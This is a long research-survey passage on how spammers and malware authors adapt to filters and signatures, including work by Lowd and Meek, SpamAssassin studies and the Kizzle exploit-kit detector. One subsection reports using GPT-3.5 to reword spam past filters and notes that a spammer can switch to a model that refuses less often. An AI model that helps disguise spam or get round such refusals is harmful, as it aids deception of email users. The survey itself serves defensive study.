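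Lowd and Meek then trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One used naive Bayes, a word-counting method, and the other used maximum entropy, which sets the weights differently. The simulated sender tried adding or removing words from one of three lists. The table gives the median number of test messages needed.

| Words the sender could try | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
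|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

In at least half of the successful runs, the disguise changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and it never changed more than 50% above that minimum. With the dictionary list, the median disguise changed 23 words for the naive Bayes filter and 10 for the maximum entropy filter. All these figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the sender couldn't find a first word that mattered.

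An email provider would probably notice someone sending 261,000 test messages to one account. But Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, not to minimise the number of messages, and they say that a sender who knows something about email needs significantly fewer. For example, such a sender can use the good-word attack, which pads spam with words typical of ordinary mail.

Keeping the rules secret slows attackers down, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because the rules may leak and outsiders can often learn them from the outcomes. Attackers also learn much more from a score than from a yes or no. The program that evaded the PDF detectors received a score for every file, which showed whether a change had helped even when the detector still blocked the file.

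Changing the filter often is another defence, and Lowd and Meek leave open how much their sender's knowledge would help against a frequently retrained filter. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) partly answer this in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* If a spam filter stays in place for months, it makes sense for spammers to write whatever gets past it. But if the provider retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails only once a week, a message that gets through now may fail by evening. The spammers do better to look for messages that will still get through after the provider retrains the filter in response.

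In effect, the spammers now move first and the filter responds. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how both sides learn, the side that updates much more slowly ends up moving first. They also find that in one standard model, logistic regression, both sides prefer that the people being classified move first. Quick retraining can therefore help a provider without making things worse for everyone it classifies.

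Word lists can change slowly. Under the weekly updates in the Chinese standard, a chatbot user could have days to try new wordings against the same list.

### Why harmful features cost more to change

In the pill example, changing the product costs twelve times as much as respelling its name. The numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect a gap like this, because the seller makes money from the pills and not from how their name is spelled.

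*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes a classifier's prediction but not the thing being predicted, from improvement, which changes both. Its example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more to get hired are improving if contributing makes people better programmers, but only gaming if good programmers just tend to contribute more.

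The pill seller who respells the product's name is gaming the filter, because the product is still fake. Switching to a legitimate product would be improvement, and a filter that caused the switch would do some good beyond keeping the advertisement out of inboxes. Surface-pattern filters rarely cause such a switch, because they nearly always leave an easier way to pass.

Tong and colleagues apply a related idea to malware. They call a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the malicious function. In a PDF that attacks the reader's computer through a script, the part that holds the script is likely to be conserved, but the author field is not. Many malicious files lack an author only because the attacker didn't bother to fill one in, so a missing author can be a good clue until attackers learn that filters check for it.

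Features that are hard for attackers to change don't always distinguish harmful items from harmless ones well. Many harmless PDF files contain scripts, and many honest shops put links in their emails. Tong and colleagues found that standard statistical methods for choosing the most informative features failed to pick out the conserved ones. A designer who selects features only by how well they separated past spam from past legitimate mail can therefore end up with many that are easy to fake.

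Earlier researchers had assumed that actions which improve the true outcome are harder than those which don't. Miller and colleagues show that nobody can construct a cost function that reflects this assumption from data without working out what causes what. They don't prove that causes are always harder to change than signs, and the opposite can also happen. A score in a programming test is a sign of skill and not a cause of it, but if the test is hard to cheat in, the easiest way to raise the score may be to learn programming.

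The price of faking also depends on what happens to people who get caught. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add the risk of an audit to the cost of making the change:

price of faking = cost of the change + chance of detection × what the person loses if caught

In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2, losing another 2 if caught. If the lender detects 5% of false statements, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, overstating assets still costs 0.2, but the expected cost including the penalty rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

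A word filter that refuses a request and lets the user try again imposes almost no penalty for a failed attempt. The operator could suspend accounts instead, but the filter's false positives would then get innocent users suspended too. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that more auditing helps only until there is just enough to deter faking, because audits sometimes accuse honest people.

### Three predictions

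If this account is right, attackers should first change the features that are easiest to change. There is some direct evidence for this, though not from spammers. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones and paid them to change particular habits. Participants sent about 24.5 more texts a week for each cent offered per text, but called only about 0.5 more people for each cent offered per person called during working hours. The raw numbers may exaggerate the difference, since people may already send many more texts than they make calls. But, as one would expect, participants also changed outgoing communication more easily than incoming, and simple measures, such as the average length of a call, more easily than complicated ones, such as how much the length varied.

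For spam and malware, this means spellings, layout and file structure should change well before the product, the payment method or the malicious function. If sellers often gave up a profitable product while an easy respelling still got past the filter, that would count against the theory.

The features that cost most to change should change last, if they change at all. In the example, once every other option costs more than 10, the seller's best choice is to send nothing. A successful filter may therefore result in few adapted messages, and a researcher who studies only the messages that still arrive will miss the senders who gave up.

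Faster feedback should also speed up change. In the selection example, B goes from 1% to 88% in three rounds, and a round can last a minute or a month. People who see at once that a platform has blocked their post should therefore adapt sooner than spammers who have to infer the blocking from falling sales. Knowing more about the rule should also help attackers adapt. When Björkegren and colleagues told participants how the app made its decisions, standard methods' predictions became 23% worse on average, compared with about 8% for a method that accounted for how hard each change was to make.

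The prediction about speed is the hardest to test by comparing settings. Social media users get quicker feedback than spammers, but they also have different readers, who may put up with odder spellings. A cleaner test would study a single platform that starts telling users which of their posts it has blocked, without changing its other rules.

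## How email spam changed after filters learned to catch it

Email spam is a good test of these predictions because people have collected it since the late 1990s and old versions of the filters still run. A researcher can check whether a filter from 2003 would have caught a message from 2006.

### Twelve years of spam and six versions of one filter

In 2010, Calais Guerra and colleagues ran about 2.2 million messages from the Spam Archive through each of six SpamAssassin releases, dated between October 2002 and June 2009. The archive gathers spam from addresses set up to attract it, and the messages dated from 1998 to early 2010. The researchers turned off the rules that consult outside blocklists because old copies of those lists weren't always available.

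SpamAssassin's developers replaced their rules quickly. The July 2003 release dropped 347 of the 655 rules in the October 2002 release and added 283 new ones. To see how well new rules kept working, the researchers counted how many of each release's new rules an average message matched in each year. The number fell after the release date for every release except the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge.

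They also identified the "best" release for each message, meaning the one with the most matching rules. Each release did best on spam from the year before it came out, except the 2002 release, which had no older release to compare against. The January 2007 release was best for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

The release could have lost first place without catching less spam, so the result doesn't necessarily show a collapse. One of its rivals was the 2009 release, whose developers had had two years to study the spam of 2007. The study also sorted the messages into four groups by which releases flagged them at the default threshold. The bottom row of the table is an average weighted by group size.

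| Group of messages | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Most common kind from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Rare until 2007, then growing | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| **All messages** | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

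The 2007 release flagged nearly all the spam in the second row, yet that kind still made up almost half of all spam in 2010. Evidently, many spammers didn't react, or didn't need to because many of their recipients had no good filter. The third row fits the idea of an arms race better, because the 2007 release caught none of that spam, which then grew until the 2009 release caught all of it.

The fourth row shows a drawback of keeping rules up to date. This spam had nearly disappeared by 2002, probably because earlier filters caught it, and the later releases mostly lacked rules for it. By 2010, it was becoming slightly more common again.

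Spammers in 2010 used both old and new methods. The 2009 filter release worked best on 60% of that year's spam, the 2007 release on more than 15%, and each older release on 10%. These figures add up to about 115%, so they can't all be right, but a large minority of spam still used older methods. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers relied on old mailing software or thought their old tricks still worked.

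### Extinction and coexistence

Calton Pu and Steve Webb had already studied how individual spam tricks rose and fell, using more than 1.4 million messages from 2003 to 2006. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, quotes Pu and Webb's terms "extinction" and "coexistence". Extinction means a trick declines to "zero or near zero" during the study, while coexistence means it keeps a sustained share of spam to the end, even though filters can detect it.

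Spammers used HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails, to hide words from simple filters. The recipient saw an ordinary word, while the filter processed fragments or codes. This trick spread in 2003, then slowly died out. Illegal characters in subject lines, by contrast, became more common after SpamAssassin's developers added a rule against them in 2003. Their use dipped at first, then grew, and fell only after 2008.

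Calais Guerra and colleagues compared how common many such tricks were before and after the release that first detected them.

| What the rule detects | First release | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer named after a numerical address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

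Spammers can easily give up fake message numbers, because customers don't see them and one update to a mailing program can correct them for all its users. Capitals in the subject line may help sales a little, but they are also easy to change. Both declines fit the prediction that spammers first change the features that are easiest to give up.

The growth in the last row probably has little to do with wording. Five of the ten rules that Calais Guerra and colleagues list as examples of coexistence concern the name a sending computer gives when it contacts a mail server. In those years spammers were moving to networks of infected home computers, which often have the kind of names these rules match. A trick can therefore spread despite a filter because spammers have changed something else about how they operate.

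Pu and Webb classed 48% of 495 SpamAssassin rules as showing extinction and 13% as showing coexistence, while the rest followed mixed or erratic patterns. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis with 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and found 51% extinction and 31% coexistence. Pu and Webb hadn't published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. They counted rules that hardly ever matched anything as extinct, so their 51% doesn't mean that spammers abandoned half of their tricks.

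### Whether spammers were reacting

Developers write filter rules from spam that has already arrived, so each release would become less effective over time even if no spammer reacted to it. Calais Guerra and colleagues, however, take the decline in each release's effectiveness as a sign that spammers notice when a filter catches their tricks.

Suppose a trick appears in 5%, 15%, 20%, 10% and 2% of spam in five successive years, only because products and mailing software change. Developers notice the trick in the third year and release a rule to detect it at the start of the fourth. The rule then matches less and less spam, just as it would if spammers were dropping the trick to evade the rule.

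Some evidence suggests this happened. SpamAssassin's developers seem to have concentrated on kinds of spam that already made up at least 10% of the total, so a rule could easily come out when that kind of spam was near its peak. The HTML tricks began to decline at the end of 2003, about half a year before SpamAssassin released its rules against them in June 2004. Those rules can't have started the decline, though other filters may have caught the tricks earlier.

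Better evidence of a reaction comes from Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) compares two ways of using HTML to hide words. One replaced letters with numerical codes and appeared in 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail in 2003. It was easy to detect because legitimate mail rarely does this, and by 2004 its share was 0%. The other broke words apart with invisible tags, which spammers could do in many ways, some of them hard to detect. Its share rose from 7% to 15%.

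Both tricks did the same job in the same year, so a general change in fashion doesn't easily explain why one vanished while the other doubled. Two tricks are a small sample, but the timing of other changes also suggests that spammers were reacting to filters. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that some filtering techniques worked well on a broad range of old spam, but spammers adapted within a week of Hotmail introducing them, which is probably too fast for natural drift. They also describe spammers opening Hotmail accounts and sending themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter.

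Some spam tricks are useful only for fooling filters. John Graham-Cumming, who catalogued spammers' methods, reported in 2004 that 80% of spam contained some kind of trickery. A favourite was to include innocent words in text the reader couldn't see. According to notes on an Apache wiki, Geoff Hulten of Microsoft said in a talk that 10% of Hotmail spam in 2004 included links to respectable sites, up from none in 2003. The note-taker interpreted this as a response to blocklists of spammers' own links.

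#### Sullivan's slow-changing spam

In the Anti-Spam Research Group's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), group member Terry Sullivan described about 2,500 spam messages from a period of two and a half years. Sullivan found that spam changed very slowly, with long stable periods and occasional jumps, contrary to the common belief that it was volatile.

Sullivan's fuller analysis in 2004 used principal component analysis, a method that replaces many related measurements with a few combined ones. Calais Guerra and colleagues report that two of these kept 86% of the information about which SpamAssassin rules each message matched. One accounted for 70% and stayed the same over time, while the other accounted for 16% and changed.

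The vocabulary of spam was stable too. Karlberger and colleagues compared the 100 most frequent words in spam from different months of 2006 and found an average overlap of about 80% in each of three archives. About 94% of one month's top 100 words were among another month's top 200.

A filter can fail even when most spam stays the same. If it catches 99% of spam and spammers change 2% of their messages so that they get through, the amount reaching inboxes roughly triples, while the average message barely changes. Juntunen, who supplied Sullivan's data, accepted a similar objection from another member of the mailing list (*spambayes-dev Digest, Vol 12, Issue 15*, 2004). A filter using Sullivan's two measurements would catch much less than the 99% or more that a useful filter needs. Juntunen still thought they could work as a simple first stage that stopped the crudest spam.

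Sullivan's method also depends on what SpamAssassin's rules can detect, so a new trick that no rule covers doesn't show up as a change.

Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old. But when they tested filters on old and new collections, the newer spam was not noticeably harder to catch. They suggest that spammers may rotate from one trick to another, much as the simulated spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' work did. Spammers clearly did react to filters, but the SpamAssassin study can't separate the effect of that reaction from the effect of rules getting old.

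### Filters that learn words, and two ways past them

By 2003, many filters used learned word scores. The most popular type, naive Bayes, starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by a factor for each word:

odds of spam = starting odds × (P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)) × …

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as occurring independently, which they don't.

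Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. A mortgage advertisement contains "refinance", which is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "lenders", which is 10 times as common. The filter multiplies these figures to get odds of 200 to 1. If it blocks messages at odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, the spammer has to bring the odds below that threshold to get the advertisement through.

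- Add good words. Three words that are each eight times as common in legitimate mail divide the odds by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, leaving about 0.4 to 1.
- Use fewer bad words. Replacing "refinance" and "lenders" with phrases whose factors are 2 and 1.5 leaves odds of 3 to 1.

The programmer Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam* had made such filters popular, saw spammers try both. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that filters were winning. His own filter caught over 99.7% of spam, and Brian Burton claimed 99.9% for SpamProbe, a filter that also used combinations of words.

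Adding random dictionary words did little to get spam past filters, because most of the words were neutral. Misspellings made spam easier to catch. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" had 0.9998, because hardly anyone writes "V1agra" in legitimate mail. Once a filter has learned a misspelling that defeats a fixed word list, the misspelling can be a better clue than the original word.

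Graham thought spammers were likely to get past filters only by rewriting their messages in less spammy language. He doubted they would manage it, because it was a lot of work and neutral language would sell less. Mailing software could insert random words, but he wrote that rewriting the message "would take AI."

Graham's success rate is probably a poor guide to how well the filters at large providers work. A personal filter learns from one person's mail, and outsiders can't test messages against it. But a spammer who finds a way past Hotmail's filter can reach millions of people.

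### Adding good words

Experiments soon showed that well-chosen words could work much better than random ones. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu added words to a short advertisement for a spyware remover, making 1,000 versions for each number of words added. SpamBayes, an open-source filter, classed 943 of the versions with 100 common English words as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. It classed none of the versions with 100 random dictionary words as legitimate. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version of both kinds.

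Lowd and Meek tested the idea on a larger scale in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), using the same types of filter and the same Hotmail messages as in their other study. They calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in old online discussions | 898 | 845 | None |
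| Common in ordinary English, less so in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | About 3,100 to 4,300 |
| Best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | About 62,000 to 69,000 |

The figures in the first two rows are for the collections of text that worked best for the spammer. Adding random dictionary words made a message more likely to be caught, because so many spammers had already used them that they had become signs of spam.

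The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but a spammer who could test messages could beat it more easily. It gave some words very large weights, so a spammer who found those words needed only a few of them. A filter's accuracy when nobody is attacking it is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist an attack.

Frequent retraining was the only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found against spammers who add words that filters associate with legitimate email. In their simulations, spammers added words from a list of 1,000 to each message until it got through or they had added 100. These attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for a naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for a maximum entropy filter. After retraining on examples of the attacks, both filters blocked about as much spam as before.

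This test favoured the defence, because the spammers kept using the same word lists after the retraining. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. That was at least plausible at Hotmail, which by 2007 asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message and could train a new filter in about an hour. But retraining can also make innocent words look suspicious, and Wittel and Wu had left open how much legitimate mail a filter would then block.

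### Using fewer bad words

Karlberger and colleagues automated the other approach in 2007. Their program found words with a high spam probability, looked up their synonyms in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and chose replacements with a lower spam probability. They tested it on 100 spam messages from May 2007, after removing all the headers (the technical lines about a message's origin and route) except the subject line.

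| Filter | Missed before, of 100 | Missed after, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 25 | 32 |
| DSPAM | 25 | 56 |
| Gmail | 15 | 23 |

The "after" figures are for the most effective version, which also disguised a few letters. Without the disguised letters, the results were almost the same, at 31, 53 and 23, so the synonyms caused nearly all of the change.

DSPAM relied mainly on word statistics and did worst. The substitutions also weakened the word-counting part of SpamAssassin, which gave its maximum spam score to 30% of the messages before the changes and only 2% afterwards. But SpamAssassin also checked links against blocklists, and rewording a message doesn't change where its links lead. Some messages got more than 10 points for a single link, when 5 were enough for blocking.

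The rewritten text could be very odd. The program suggested "nexus" for "link" and "locomote" for "go", and it turned "weight loss results" into "weight passing results". It also had few synonyms to choose from. In the more aggressive setting, it tried to replace about 36 words per message but found no synonym in 23% of cases, and brand names were especially difficult. In 2007, automatic rewriting worked to some extent, but it made the spammer's message less clear.

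### Signals other than wording

Graham had already expected the contest to center on links, since nearly every spam message needs a way for customers to respond. Providers also began checking the sender's network address, which is harder to disguise than text. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman describe how spammers got around this too. Blocklists typically updated every hour, so some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update, then switched to another. Others rented infected home computers, in one case for $3 per computer per month.

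Wang, Irani and Pu's *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013) found signs of such changes in 5.1 million messages from the Spam Archive. The average message passed through about two computers on its way to the recipient in 1998 and almost eight in 2013. These counts come from message headers, which spammers can partly forge. The study also isn't independent of the one by Calais Guerra and colleagues, because both used the same archive.

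The topics of spam also changed. Wang and colleagues tracked them with a program that groups words into topics by how often they occur together. "Business news" was the most common topic until 2004. Several others, including software, sex products and medicines, then led at different times, and by 2013 the most common was "account information", such as fake notices from social networks. Filters may have had little to do with this, since the growing popularity of social networks gave criminals new companies to imitate and new passwords to steal.

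Large email providers now rely heavily on checking who sent a message. SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, list the computers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that receiving servers can check. DMARC lets the owner say what should happen to mail that fails these checks. Since February 2024, Google has required all three from anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo introduced similar rules for bulk senders at the same time. Microsoft began requiring all three from large senders to its Outlook.com addresses in May 2025.

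Authentication lets an email provider attach a reputation to a domain, but it doesn't show that the sender is honest. When Microsoft and others introduced an early version called SenderID, spammers adopted it faster than legitimate companies did, by registering new domains and setting them up correctly. Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%, or 15 complaints for every 5,000 messages. Spammers can't lower that rate just by avoiding words that trigger a filter, though they can spread their mail over many domains.

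### Spam written by language models

Rewriting a message is now very cheap. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword old spam for about 0.17 cents per message. They then tested the reworded messages on SpamAssassin, using only those it had caught in their original form.

| Version of the messages | Passed after replacing single words | Passed after rewording by the model |
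|---|---|---|
| Original headers | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) |
| Most headers removed | 0 of 189 (0%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

Josten and Weis emphasise the 73.7%, but 9.4% is closer to what a spammer could expect, because real messages arrive with headers. Much of the evidence SpamAssassin used was outside the text, since removing most of the headers raised the share of spam it missed from 38% to 91%, even before any rewording.

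The spam was also almost 20 years old, and Josten and Weis used SpamAssassin's default settings. With those settings, its learned word filter stays off until it has been trained on at least 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and they don't mention training it. Their results may therefore reflect the handwritten rules more than the Bayesian filters in the paper's title. GPT-3.5 refused to reword roughly a fifth of the messages, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%, but a spammer can choose a model that refuses less often.

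Spammers have taken up language models quickly. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, studied malicious and unwanted messages from February 2022 to April 2025, supplied by the email security company Barracuda. They couldn't know whether a person or a model had written each message, but people almost certainly wrote the ones from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They could therefore use those earlier messages to check how often their detector wrongly labelled human writing as machine-written.

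By one estimate, language models were writing at least 51% of spam by April 2025, but only 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a criminal typically asks someone such as a finance director for a payment. These attacks depend on a few carefully aimed messages, so criminals gain less from producing text in bulk.

According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), machine-written spam was more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written spam, but conveyed about as much urgency. Spammers seem to have improved their English without toning down their sales pitch, which Graham had expected they would have to do to get past filters. Some messages were reworded versions of one another, which Barracuda interprets as spammers testing which wording gets past filters and attracts more clicks.

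It is less clear how much the rewording helps. Barracuda, which sells protection against such mail, says that polished language probably helps messages avoid detection, but the study covers messages that Barracuda's own systems had detected. Machine-written messages could therefore make up more or less than 51% of the spam that people see, depending on whether they get through more or less often than other spam.

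Better writing may not make much difference to readers either. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which a program searched the web for information about each of 7,700 people and a language model used it to write them an email. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing emails, and it made no difference whether a human or a model had written the generic ones. Personalised messages also share less text, so a filter that looks for copies of known spam has less to match.

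## How malware changed after antivirus signatures caught it

Malware writers can change the form of their code with very little effort, as long as the program still does the same thing, because a computer will run it however strange it looks to a person. Spammers have less freedom because customers must still be able to read a disguised advertisement.

### Signatures, packing and polymorphism

A good signature matches every copy of a piece of malware and no legitimate program. If it is too short, it will cause false alarms by chance. There are 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, possible four-byte strings, so 100 billion bytes of random data would contain any particular one about 23 times, but would almost certainly not contain a particular 16-byte string. Real files aren't random, and programs share a lot of code, so an analyst also has to avoid strings that other software uses. But a longer signature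 is easier to break, because it has more fixed bytes for an attacker to change.

Packing hides the bytes that a signature matches by wrapping the malware in code that unpacks it at run time. Suppose a signature matches three bytes with the values 72, 15 and 201. A packer that adds 10 to every byte stores them as 82, 25 and 211. An unpacker at the front of the file subtracts 10 again before the program runs. The signature no longer matches the file, but the computer runs the same program. If the packer adds 33 instead, the stored bytes change again.

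An antivirus company can't block every packed file, because legitimate developers also pack software to make it smaller or harder to copy. But it can write a signature for the unpacker, which has to stay in a form the computer can run. Polymorphic malware makes this harder by giving each copy a new outer form, often including a new unpacker.

The Cascade virus encrypted most of its own code in the late 1980s, and in 1990 Mark Washburn wrote a virus called 1260 that also varied the code that decrypted it. By 1992, a virus writer known as Dark Avenger had released a toolkit that let others add this kind of variation, called polymorphism, to their own viruses. According to Arete, an incident-response firm, the early examples typically changed their encryption or obfuscation (code written to be hard to read) and didn't add new functions. Antivirus developers responded by running suspicious programs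 in a simulated computer until they decrypted themselves, then searching the decrypted code.

### Which layer changes

An exploit kit is a ready-made set of attacks on web browsers. When someone opens a page that carries one, the kit checks the browser and its plug-ins for known flaws, then uses one to install malware. Criminals have sold such kits since at least 2006, and the Blackhole kit of 2010 was simple enough for beginners to use.

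For *Kizzle*, Stock, Livshits and Zorn (2016) collected copies of an exploit kit called Nuclear from June 1 to August 31, 2014, and recorded how it changed. Its developers made 13 small changes to the packer, which hides the kit's code, and only one altered how the packer worked. They removed nothing from the code inside, but added a check for antivirus software on July 29 and an attack on a flaw in Silverlight, a Microsoft plug-in, on August 27.

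Most changes to the packer involved a few words that could give the kit away. The kit had to use a JavaScript command that runs text as code, and its developers expected signatures to match it. They hid the command's name by inserting filler characters, which the packer removed at run time. A typical update only replaced the filler. Spammers had split up words with invisible HTML tags in much the same way.

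The inner code was harder to replace because it depended on working attacks, which were scarce. Nuclear still included an attack on a 2010 flaw in Adobe Reader. Kit authors also copied code from one another. Nuclear's antivirus check was identical to one that appeared in a rival kit, RIG, in May. If the check found certain security products on the victim's computer, the kit stopped the attack to avoid detection. All this fits the prediction that attackers change the features that are hardest to replace last.

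Stock and colleagues also tracked the unpacked code of four kits through August. For each day, they compared the code with that of all earlier days and recorded the closest match. The match was never below 99% for Angler or 96% for Nuclear. RIG's code sometimes changed by half from one day to the next, but mainly because it was short and contained changing web addresses.

Comparing each version only with its closest match can hide slow change. If 2% of a kit's code changed every day, each version would match the previous one at 98%, yet little more than half of the original might remain after a month (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). The study lists only a few inner changes for Nuclear, which suggests that this didn't happen to that kit, but it gives no such list for the other three.

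The Nuclear dates also give a rough idea of how quickly signatures go out of date. Between June 1 and August 26, the kit's developers replaced 13 versions of the packer. The median version lasted five days, two lasted only two days, and one lasted 23. A signature that depended on the exact filler would have stopped matching new copies each time the filler changed.

### Why the attacker's turn is shorter

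When a new variant gets through, someone has to notice it. An analyst then finds copies, writes a signature that matches all of them but no legitimate file, tests it and sends it to customers. The attacker's work is easier because he only has to change the code until the antivirus program stops flagging it, and a script can do most of this for him. He can check each attempt with his own copy of the program or with a service such as VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus engines.

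In slides for a talk on the study, Stock and colleagues label the defender's steps "days" and the attacker's "hours". Mistakes also do the defender more harm, since a bad signature can block legitimate pages for many customers.

Suppose the defender takes D days to catch each new variant, and the attacker then takes A days to replace it. The share of the time that the kit gets through is

D / (D + A)

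If D is six days and A is half a day, the kit gets through 92% of the time. If the defender cuts D to six hours, the share falls to 33%, with A unchanged. These figures are a worst case because they assume that every change by the attacker works against every signature. The commercial antivirus engine in the study missed only about 10% of the samples from the four kits in August.

It did worst on the Nuclear kit, missing 27%. The kit's developers changed the filler four times in the ten days from August 17. The first handwritten signature that seemed to be written in response appeared on August 25, and the developers changed the filler again the next day. Stock and colleagues point out that older signatures may have kept working for part of that time, but they clearly didn't work for all of it.

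One change to Angler caused the largest gap in detection. Until August 13, Angler's web page included an attack on Java with a distinctive string that was visible without unpacking, and the engine's signature matched that string. That day, Angler's developers moved the string into the packed part of the page, so it appeared only after unpacking, and only if the visitor had a vulnerable version of Java. The new variants went undetected for about six days.

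In August, the engine missed 4,213 Angler samples, most of them apparently because one string had moved. That was only 10.5% of the month's Angler samples, even though six days is about a fifth of the month. Either Angler was less active than usual that week or the engine still caught some of it.

### Turning reused code against the attacker

If the inner code hardly changes, a defender can use it to recognise a new disguise. This is the idea behind Kizzle, the system that Stock and colleagues built to write signatures automatically. Automatic signature writing was not new. As they recount, Kephart and Arnold had proposed a system in 1994 that used a large collection of legitimate software to pick byte strings unlikely to cause false alarms. Kizzle's contribution was to track exploit kits through their reused code, in four steps:

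1. It reduces each script to a sequence of general types, such as keyword, name, punctuation and string, so that random variable names make no difference.
2. It groups scripts whose sequences differ by no more than 10%.
3. It takes one script from each group, unpacks it and measures its overlap with known malware, using a method designed to detect plagiarism in code.
4. If the overlap is large enough, it writes a signature for the packed scripts in that group.

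In the last step, Kizzle writes the signature. Suppose three packed scripts contain `Kx4=load("q7")`, `b9Tz=load("m2")` and `R3e=load("z8")`. Kizzle copies the parts that are the same in all three and writes a pattern for the parts that differ. The resulting signature matches three or four letters or digits, then `=load("`, then two more letters or digits, then `")`. Real signatures are much longer, covering up to 200 pieces of code in a row.

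The inner code therefore determines whether a group is malicious, but the signature sent to customers describes the packing, so existing antivirus programs can use it without unpacking anything. People still have to supply known examples of each kit, and Stock and colleagues also wrote an unpacker for each of the four kits.

Kizzle's evaluation used data from Internet Explorer users, collected when a page loaded ActiveX content (a kind of browser add-on that attackers often abused). There were 80,000 to 500,000 samples a day, and 50 machines took about 90 minutes to process each day's samples. Over four weeks, Kizzle's false positive rate stayed under 0.03% and its false negative rate under 5%.

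| Kit | Malicious samples | Missed by antivirus engine | Missed by Kizzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angler | 40,026 | 4,213 (10.5%) | 196 (0.5%) |
| Sweet Orange | 11,315 | 2 (0.02%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Nuclear | 6,106 | 1,671 (27.4%) | 8 (0.1%) |
| RIG | 1,409 | 30 (2.1%) | 144 (10.2%) |
| **All four** | 58,856 | 5,916 (10.1%) | 349 (0.6%) |

(The paper gives the engine's total as 7,587, but that seems to count the Nuclear misses twice.)

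Most of Kizzle's advantage over the handwritten signatures comes from Angler and Nuclear. On RIG it did worse than they did, and RIG accounted for 241 of its 266 false positives. RIG was rare in the data and changed a lot from day to day, while Kizzle needed at least 50 similar samples to form a group. Kizzle also missed some of the first new Angler variants on August 13 because there were too few similar samples.

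Attackers who can get around a signature within hours don't always do so. The antivirus engine caught nearly all of Sweet Orange for a month, presumably because its signatures matched something that the kit's developers didn't change.

The engine had 647 false positives, more than twice as many as Kizzle. One of Kizzle's was code from PluginDetect, a legitimate library that websites used to detect visitors' plug-ins, which Kizzle flagged because it had a 79% overlap with Nuclear. Code that an attacker rarely changes may be copied from a legitimate program.

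#### Limits of the result

The test covered four kits, one month and one antivirus engine. Stock and colleagues checked about 7,000 files by hand, with some help from scripts, but they built their list of malicious samples mainly from what Kizzle or the antivirus engine had flagged. They searched the remaining samples only for web addresses typical of known kits, and found none. If both systems missed the same malware, the true miss rates would be higher than reported.

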